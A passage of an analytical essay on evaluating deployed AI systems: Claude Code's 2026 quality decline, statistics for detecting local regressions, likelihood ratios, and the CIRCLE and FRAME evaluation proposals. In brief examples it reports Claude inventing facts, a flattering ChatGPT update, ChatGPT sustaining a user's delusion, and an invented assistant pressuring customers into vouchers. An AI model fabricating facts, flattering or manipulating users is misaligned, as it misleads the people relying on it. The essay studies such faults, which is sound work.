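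Individual conversations gave more evidence against adaptive thinking. A user in the Hacker News discussion supplied the codes for five sessions, which let Cherny read them. All five had run at high effort, so the lower default had not caused the problems. Claude had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it had not reasoned at all, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny said adaptive thinking seemed to give some turns too little reasoning and suggested switching it off.

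Five conversations from one dissatisfied user cannot show how common this was. The user switched adaptive thinking off and soon reported more poor results, but another user said that switching it off made a huge difference. Still, Cherny read the conversations and found a plausible fourth cause that Anthropic's later account does not discuss. If it was a real fault, the three official causes explain only part of what Laurenzo's team experienced.

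### How Anthropic found the causes

The lower effort needed little investigation, because Anthropic had made the change deliberately and knew that it reduced quality somewhat. Anthropic learned from users that they preferred better answers to faster ones.

Engineers had to reproduce the caching bug to find it, and two unrelated experiments made that harder. One, run only inside the company, changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees could miss it even when they tested the public version.

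An invented example shows how much such an experiment can mislead engineers. Suppose that 20% of test sessions sit idle for more than an hour, and that all of these should trigger the bug. Engineers would almost certainly see it in 50 sessions. If a display experiment suppresses the bug in 90% of the affected sessions, only 2% of all sessions will show it, and there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 will. The engineers may then blame users' expectations or prompts.

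The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by employees. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic calls the fault a corner case because it arose only in stale sessions, but some customers regularly worked in such sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 stale sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

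Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one bug that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how many others the reviewer would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

Anthropic found the problem with the length limit by ablation, in which engineers removed individual lines from the instructions and compared the evaluation results with those for the full instructions. The limit had passed several weeks of testing before its release. One evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

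Finding the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. But Anthropic has not published the number of tasks or the results of the other evaluations, and someone who tests many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. Removing one line at a time can also miss the effects of lines in combination. If two instructions each make the model too brief, removing either one may change nothing, because the other still makes it too brief. This was a real possibility, since Anthropic says the length limit did harm in combination with other changes to the instructions.

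### How an average hides a local decline

Each change affected different people at different times, and together they looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline. A programmer who started a new session for every task could truthfully report no forgetfulness in the same week that a colleague found Claude unusable. Averaging their results would understate how serious the fault was for the colleague.

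Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 70% of tasks, and a bug lowers that by 10 percentage points in 15% of the traffic. The overall success rate falls by only 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points, to 68.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* between two equal groups, an evaluator needs approximately this many tasks in each:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the normal success rate, 0.7, and 2.8 is the number of standard errors that Kaplan's test also required. The number of tasks rises steeply as the bug affects a smaller share of the traffic:

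| Share of traffic affected | Fall in the average (points) | Tasks needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 330 |
| 50% | 5 | 1,300 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 14,600 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 132,000 |

An evaluator who looked only at the affected 15% of tasks would need about 330 tasks per group instead of 14,600. Collecting 330 affected tasks from ordinary traffic would mean going through about 2,200, still far fewer than 14,600. But the evaluator has to know which tasks to look at. A company can divide its traffic by model, plan, session length, idle time and many other things, and if it tests 20 harmless divisions at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect one false alarm. A complaint such as "Claude forgets everything when I come back from lunch" suggests testing one division, idle time, which the evaluator can then check on sessions that played no part in the complaint.

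Adding tasks to an evaluation won't reveal a fault that none of them triggers. An evaluation that opens a new session for each task and finishes it within an hour would not have triggered the caching bug, however many tasks it ran.

Overlapping problems also make repairs harder to judge. When Anthropic restored high effort for some customers on 7 April, the caching bug remained active for three more days. A customer who returned to an old session on 8 April might have concluded that more effort did not help. Anthropic could have separated the two effects by comparing new sessions with stale ones at each effort level, before and after the repair.

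### What Anthropic changed, and what it had promised in 2025

Anthropic said it would have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the instructions, to keep removing lines one at a time, and to make these changes easier to review. Changes that might reduce the quality of Claude's work would also go through a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain its product decisions.

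A gradual rollout is probably the most useful of these measures for finding causes, because Anthropic can run it as an A/B test if it chooses at random who gets each change first. Anthropic would still have to examine the right sessions and measure the quality of the work, since an average over all sessions could hide a fault that affects only some of them, as it did in the spring.

Anthropic had made similar promises in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which described three overlapping faults in the servers that ran Claude in August and September 2025. One fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code during the period had at least one message misdirected. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered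 from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

If the first fault had lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points in 0.8% of requests, an evaluator using the overall average would have needed about 5 million tasks per group to detect it. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that served customers. Those were sensible responses to server faults, but the 2026 faults were in Claude Code's settings, its handling of old sessions and its instructions. Testing the servers would not have found them unless the tests also ran the public version of Claude Code, with its default settings, in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

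## What the cases share and how to combine the evidence

The eight cases involve very different deployed systems, but each centers on a claim about the system and several kinds of evidence for or against it.

| Case | Claim at issue | Observation | Records | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update of April 2025 | The update is better for users | Employees' trial conversations | Users' complaints after launch | Offline tests, A/B test |
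| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Emotional use harms people | Very little, to protect privacy | Usage logs | AI-graded counts, survey, randomised trial |
| Delusions | Newer models reinforce delusions less | Graders' notes, close reading of transcripts | Lawsuits, news reports, users' transcripts | Scored conversations with simulated users |
| AI tools for programmers | AI saves programmers time | Screen recordings, interviews | Claude Code sessions, GitHub activity | Randomised trials, surveys |
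| AI Consult in Kenya | The tool improves care | Watching and interviewing clinicians | Medical notes, hidden alerts, safety reports | Physicians' ratings, patient outcomes |
| Waymo | The cars are safer than human drivers | Reading crash accounts one by one | Crash reports, bus cameras, recall filings | Crashes per mile |
| Models behind one name | The model has not changed | Users' impressions | Release notes, changelogs | Repeated prompts, log probabilities |
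| Claude Code in spring 2026 | The product has got worse | Reading individual sessions | Complaints, session files, changelog | Anthropic's evaluations |

The next table shows what first revealed a problem, what changed between observations, and who had access to the evidence.

| Case | First sign of a problem | What changed | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | Observation: testers' unease | The model and its training signals | OpenAI |
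| Emotional reliance | Measurement: AI-graded logs | Models, safeguards and users | OpenAI for the logs, OpenAI and MIT for the trial |
| Delusions | Records: news reports and transcripts | The model behind an alias | OpenAI for real traffic, anyone for staged conversations |
| Programmers | Measurement: the first trial | Tools, participants, tasks and pay | Researchers who recruited developers, and employers |
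| AI Consult | Measurement: the rate of unresolved red alerts | Software speed, instructions and coaching | Penda and its research partners |
| Waymo | Records: Waymo's monitoring and television footage | Software, types of road and reporting rules | Anyone for crash reports, Waymo for mileage |
| Models behind one name | Records: complaints about GPT-4 | Weights, hosting or settings, often unknown | Anyone who could send prompts, but only providers knew the causes |
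| Claude Code | Records: users' complaints | Effort setting, session handling and instructions | Users for their own sessions, Anthropic for the rest |

### What revealed the problems

In five of the eight cases, the first sign came from employees' impressions or from records. The evaluators had no suitable measure at the time for faults such as flattery or driving past a school bus. In the other three, a measurement revealed something that people could not easily notice. Programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and no single ChatGPT user could know that emotional use was concentrated in a small group.

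These eight cases became known because something went wrong or because the evidence conflicted, so five out of eight is not a success rate for hunches and complaints.

The amount of evidence each case needed depended on the claim. One complete transcript proved that ChatGPT could sustain a delusion for weeks, and one recurrence proved that a Waymo recall had not removed a fault. A claim about how often something happens also needs a denominator, such as miles driven or conversations held. A claim that AI made a difference needs a comparison, and even a randomised trial with more than 9,000 patients left it unclear whether AI Consult helped them. Some disputes arose because people used evidence for one kind of claim to support another, as when Waymo answered reports of cars in closed lanes by pointing out that nobody had been hurt.

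Companies usually held the evidence that could have answered the question. Outsiders made progress by paying volunteers or staging conversations to produce their own evidence, or by using records that the company did not control, such as film from school buses and session files on a programmer's own computer.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

When two methods agree, they may both be right about the system, or they may share a bias. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They treated every test score as reflecting both the trait it is meant to measure and the method that produced it. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and calculates the correlation between every pair of results.

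The matrix of correlations should then meet four conditions. Different methods should agree substantially on the same trait. That agreement should be stronger than any correlation between results that share neither trait nor method. It should preferably be stronger than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should show a similar pattern of correlations with each other whichever method the researcher uses.

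Few of the studies that Campbell and Fiske examined met all four criteria. In one from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. Children probably rated the classmates they liked as both polite and honest.

A company could have the same problem with its customers' ratings. Suppose customers and expert readers each rate 40 chatbots for warmth and accuracy, with these invented correlations:

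| | Warmth (customers) | Accuracy (customers) | Warmth (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (customers) | 0.70 | | |
| Warmth (experts) | 0.60 | 0.45 | |
| Accuracy (experts) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Customers and experts agree fairly well about warmth (0.60). But customers' ratings of accuracy match experts' ratings of warmth (0.45) better than they match experts' ratings of accuracy (0.30). Customers' two ratings also match each other (0.70) better than either matches either expert rating. Customers seem to mistake a friendly answer for an accurate one, so the company should not use their ratings to measure accuracy.

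Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods disagree about a trait. Both methods may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The last possibility is easy to forget. For example, if two graders keep disagreeing about sycophancy, the term may cover two behaviors that need separate measures, praising the user and giving in to the user.

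Few evaluations of AI use the full design, because it requires every method to measure every trait. Desai and colleagues had to adapt it because their 56 benchmarks were not designed to fit together. They found that a model's ranking on one reasoning benchmark often matched its ranking on knowledge benchmarks about as well as it matched its ranking on other reasoning benchmarks. A buyer should therefore be sceptical when a company presents reasoning and knowledge scores as separate evidence.

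*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original design. The researchers gave language models the personalities of fictional characters, public figures and anonymous chatbot users. Each simulated person filled in a questionnaire about itself, chose what to do in 30 situations, and wrote answers that an AI grader scored. Across three datasets, a trait's scores from different methods matched each other more closely than they matched scores for other traits in 63% to 75% of tests.

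That result is less impressive because the same model produced all three measures. An online community had also rated the personalities of the well-known characters and figures. The choices and the written answers had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.71 with the questionnaire but only 0.57 and 0.52 with the community's ratings. The community's ratings were less detailed, which may explain part of the gap. But the model would also produce such a gap if it had a consistent style of its own, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their checks cannot rule this out. In *EviDial* (2026), a study of AI predictions of depression, different protocols agreed on the same symptom (0.74) much better than one protocol's results for different symptoms agreed with each other (0.31). The paper is similarly cautious and does not treat this as independent confirmation of validity.

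The matrix has two limitations for an evaluator who studies one product. It needs many things to compare, and a company comparing an old version with a new one has only two. The company can compare conversations instead, but then it learns whether its methods rank conversations similarly, which is a different question. Correlations also ignore changes in level. If an AI grader starts marking every conversation one point lower, its correlations stay the same while the average score falls. A matrix can help an evaluator choose measures before a study starts, but it cannot show whether the product has changed.

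### Joint displays

A joint display is a table that puts numbers and observations side by side for each claim, with a final column for what they imply together. Researchers who mix methods use joint displays because contradictions are easy to miss when statistics and interviews are in separate chapters. The next table is an invented example for the airline's assistant after an update.

| Claim | Numbers | Observations | What follows |
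|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes fewer refund mistakes | Wrong refunds fell from 3.1% to 2.2% | In 14 of 60 conversations, it refused refunds that customers were owed | Count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments |
| Customers are happier | The average rating rose from 4.1 to 4.3 | Eight of ten customers who gave up never saw the rating box | Survey people who left early |
| Staff have less work | Handovers to staff fell by 15% | Staff spent longer on each case because the assistant's summaries were wrong | Measure total staff time |
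| The assistant does not pressure customers | No data | Two customers said it had pushed them to accept vouchers | Read more conversations and then design a count |

All three numbers are correct, but each supports a narrower claim than the claim listed beside it. The last row may be the most useful because it has no number. If OpenAI had drawn up such a table in April 2025, the row for flattery would have listed the testers' unease but no measurement, and the good A/B result would have been in a different row.

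Evaluators should list their claims before they see the results. Otherwise they will be tempted to start with the numbers they have and look for quotations to illustrate them. It also helps to state how many conversations were read and how many fitted the description, as in the first row, because readers can't tell from a single quotation whether the description fitted 1 conversation in 60 or 50 in 60.

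A joint display does not show how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so two sensible people could look at the same row and disagree about whether to delay a launch.

### Weighing signals with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio gives each signal a weight. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the fault is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the fault is absent. A ratio above 1 makes the fault more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. The evaluator starts with the odds of a fault before any evidence and multiplies them by each ratio in turn:

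odds after the evidence = odds before × first ratio × second ratio × ...

Suppose a company expects one update in five to make its chatbot noticeably more flattering, so the odds for any given update are 1:4, or 0.25. A tester warns that the latest update seems off, offline tests find no problems, and users in an A/B test like the update. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Signal | Chance of the signal if the update flatters | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of flattery so far |
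|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| Tester's warning | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| Clean offline tests | 72% | 90% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Positive A/B test | 84% | 70% | 1.2 | 49% |

The final odds are 0.25 × 4 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the final probability is 0.96 / 1.96, or about 49%.

The likelihood ratios give weaker support for launching the update than a simple count of two good results against one vague complaint. The offline tests offer little reassurance because a flattering update would usually pass them too. The good A/B result slightly increases the suspicion that the update is flattering, since people tend to like flattery.

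The same calculation can show which test to run next. Suppose staff can count unearned compliments in a few hundred answers, and that this count would catch 90% of flattering updates and wrongly flag 10% of the others. A bad result would multiply the odds by nine, raising the probability that the update is flattering to about 90%, while a clean result would divide the odds by nine and lower it to about 10%. Either result would be far more useful than the result of a larger A/B test of whether users were pleased.

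Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes the earlier signals into account. Suppose a second tester also warns about the update. If she formed her opinion independently, her warning also has a ratio of 4, and the probability rises from 49% to 79%. If she was repeating what the first tester had told her, the probability stays at 49%.

Most real cases fall between copying and independent judgment. Suppose the second tester has a 50% chance of adopting her colleague's view and a 50% chance of judging for herself. Once the first tester has warned, the chance that she warns too is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 80% if the update flatters, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 57.5% if it does not. Her warning is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the update flatters as if it does not, and the probability that it flatters rises to only 57%.

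Campbell and Fiske found this problem in ratings of clinical psychologists by staff, by teammates and by the psychologists themselves. Staff and teammates agreed most closely, but the staff could see the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Shared sources also weakened several apparent confirmations in the eight cases. The insurers' institute and Waymo used the same mileage, and OpenAI's A/B test and training both rewarded user approval. Evaluators can sometimes prevent the overlap. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges did not rate models from their own provider.

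One fair objection is that likelihood ratios are guesses, and that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks more precise than it is. A company could instead estimate the ratios by recording testers' concerns before every launch and checking later how the launch turned out. Suppose its testers had objected to 6 of 10 updates that proved flattering and 9 of 60 that did not. Dividing 60% by 15% gives the ratio of 4 in the example. But with so few launches, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 8.8, which puts the final probability between 30% and 68%. The record would also be incomplete, because the company could not learn whether testers were right about an update it blocked.

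The objection is a good reason not to report "49%" as a finding, but a weaker reason to avoid the exercise. People who decide informally also give weights to a warning and a test result, but nobody else can see or question those weights. In this example, changing the weights would also affect the probability more than the decision, because even a 30% chance of a flattering update would justify spending a day counting compliments.

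### Separating changes in the system, its users and the instrument

An evaluator who compares June with March also has to work out how much of any difference comes from the system, from its users and from the grader.

The best solution is to run the old and new versions in an A/B test. If the same grader scores both without knowing which is which, differences in users and grading should largely cancel out. When an A/B test is impossible, the evaluator can estimate each change separately if someone has kept the old outputs.

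Suppose the airline's assistant gave a wrong answer in 2.0% of conversations in March and 2.6% in June. By June, a new version of the assistant and a new AI grader were in use. Summer storms had also doubled the share of customers with disrupted flights to 20%, and these customers ask harder questions. The evaluator first runs the new grader on the stored March conversations. She then recalculates the March rate as if 20% of customers had disrupted flights then too.

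| | Error rate, ordinary customers | Error rate, disrupted customers | Share disrupted | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, original grader | 1.6% | 5.6% | 10% | 2.0% |
| March, new grader | 1.7% | 5.7% | 10% | 2.1% |
| March, new grader, June's mix | 1.7% | 5.7% | 20% | 2.5% |
| June | 1.8% | 5.8% | 20% | 2.6% |

Of the 0.6-point rise, regrading accounts for 0.1 points and the change in the mix of customers for 0.4. That leaves 0.1 points, a sixth of the apparent decline, attributable to the system.

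Even that remainder may be noise. With 10,000 conversations from each month, the standard error of the last step is about 0.24 points, so the evaluator has no good evidence that the system became worse or better. A side-by-side test would need roughly 390,000 conversations with each version to reliably detect a real change of 0.1 points. Most companies would do better to look for a larger decline among a particular group of customers.

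The result can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the new version had made no difference to ordinary customers but had raised the error rate for disrupted ones from 5.7% to 6.2%. The June total would still be 2.6%. The system would account for 0.1 points of the rise with June's mix of customers but 0.05 points with March's, because a smaller share of March's customers were disrupted. Both answers are valid, so the evaluator should state which mix she used.

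Adjusting for the mix is only appropriate if something other than the AI system, such as a storm, caused it to change. If an update makes a chatbot more affectionate and lonely people start using it more, the new mix is partly an effect of the update, and adjusting for it would hide some of what the company wants to know.

For regrading, the evaluator should store the instructions and documents the system received as well as its answers, because a grader may need them to judge whether an answer was right. She should shuffle old and new conversations so that the grader cannot tell them apart by date. An AI grader should run on a fixed model snapshot, since the model behind an alias can change between the two months. The evaluator can check both graders' error rates against a few hundred conversations with careful human labels.

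When the old version of a system is no longer available and nobody kept its outputs, a second system that did not change can serve as a partial control, as GPT-4o did when GPT-5's scores in the delusion tests reversed.

Side-by-side tests also miss some effects, since they usually last only a few weeks. People may need longer to become dependent on a chatbot or to learn which tasks to give a coding agent. To measure those effects, an evaluator has to keep some users on the old version for months, and METR's experience suggests that many will refuse if they believe the new one is better.

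### CIRCLE and FRAME

Two proposals from 2026 try to make this kind of combined evaluation standard practice. One is *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a six-stage procedure published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. Its name is short for the stages.

| Stage | What evaluators do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask people outside the development team what they expect and fear from the system | Context brief |
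| Identify | Turn those concerns into constructs, test scenarios and measures | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Run trials with varied participants, alongside automated tests | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Connect what happened in the trials to the constructs | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Explain the findings to the people who have to act on them | Stakeholder insights brief |
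| Extend | Monitor the system and return to earlier stages when conditions change | Continuous monitoring plan |

In the paper's example, teachers and parents at a school worry that staff and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators turn that worry into something they can observe, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. They compare these observations with automated tests of the same scenarios, and later monitor whether pupils' results change.

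The procedure's best feature is that every number must trace back to a concern somebody stated. OpenAI's launch process in April 2025 did not link any number to the concern about flattery. But stakeholders can state only the concerns they have, and few people would have named school buses or idle coding sessions in advance. CIRCLE allows for this by including exploratory signals in its last stage, but it doesn't specify which signals to look for or how.

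The school is hypothetical, and the paper reports no trial of the method. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is slower than automated tests and takes more resources. Penda's work in Kenya resembled parts of the approach, in that staff watched clinicians, changed the tool and monitored the result. Penda still needed a separate randomised trial to test whether patients benefited.

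The other proposal, FRAME, would provide shared facilities so that each organisation does not have to run its own trials. In its "testing sandbox", thousands of paid or volunteer panellists would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report where they changed, ignored or abandoned the output. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same scenarios. People and an AI grader would score both sets of results using the same criteria. A "metrics hub" would then turn the scores into six families of indicators, ranging from how much people use a system to its effects on culture.

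A sensible design is to have both people and the AI grader score the scripted sessions and the human ones. If they agree about the scripted sessions but disagree about the human ones, the grader is probably missing something about how people use the system. If the sessions are scored on several criteria, the scores could also fill a matrix like Campbell and Fiske's.

However, evaluators using the sandbox would not observe systems in ordinary use. *Real-World AI Evaluation*, the paper that describes FRAME, explains that the sandbox would recreate an organisation's work using substitute scenarios rather than the organisation's own data. This protects privacy but makes the sandbox a form of offline evaluation, although a much more realistic one than a benchmark. It could miss a fault that appears only when a real programmer resumes work after lunch.

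FRAME's main example, a transport company deciding which tasks to automate, is also hypothetical. The paper does not specify formulas for its indicators, and Virginia State University's *FRAME* page describes aims and facilities but reports no completed trial. Organisations can pay to sponsor trials on their own uses of AI. According to the paper, sponsors will have no control over methods, analysis or publication, which is an important safeguard because they may want a favourable result.

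The closest thing to a test of these ideas is ARIA, an earlier project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* lists Reva Schwartz, who later co-wrote both proposals, as the programme's lead. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Scripted prompts, red-teamers and ordinary users tested each application on one or more of three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. Expert annotators labelled the conversations, and the human testers answered questionnaires.

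The full report, NIST (2025), gives example scores for three applications. Scores go up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. NIST warns against comparing scores across the applications because each does a different task.

| Test and source of the judgement | Trip planner | Television assistant | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
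| Red-teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Ordinary use, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary use, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The figures are consistent with averaging the annotators' and testers' scores within each type of test and then taking the highest of the three results. The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 therefore comes entirely from a short script of prompts, while its score from ordinary use was 2.80. Taking the highest result is cautious, but a reader who saw only the overall score would not know that ordinary users had far less trouble.

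Users were also more worried than annotators about the television assistant but less worried about the meal planner. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out why. The table of separate scores, which is close to a joint display, is more useful for that purpose than the index NIST calculated from it.

The pilot showed that one team can collect all these kinds of evidence about the same applications, but it did not test whether anyone made a better decision as a result. NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual in September 2026. Published examples from users of a method would help a little. The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces case studies of organisations working through the questions in another evaluation playbook. Case studies can show that a procedure is practical, but the organisations might have made the same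 choices without it.

Neither CIRCLE nor FRAME comes with evidence that it improves decisions. To test this, researchers could recruit 60 organisations that are about to choose an AI tool, give a random half a combined evaluation and the rest the usual benchmark results, and check a year later which tools people still used and how much rework those tools caused. For now, an organisation could reasonably try CIRCLE's first stage, since asking staff and customers what worries them costs little. It could wait for better evidence before paying for the full procedure.
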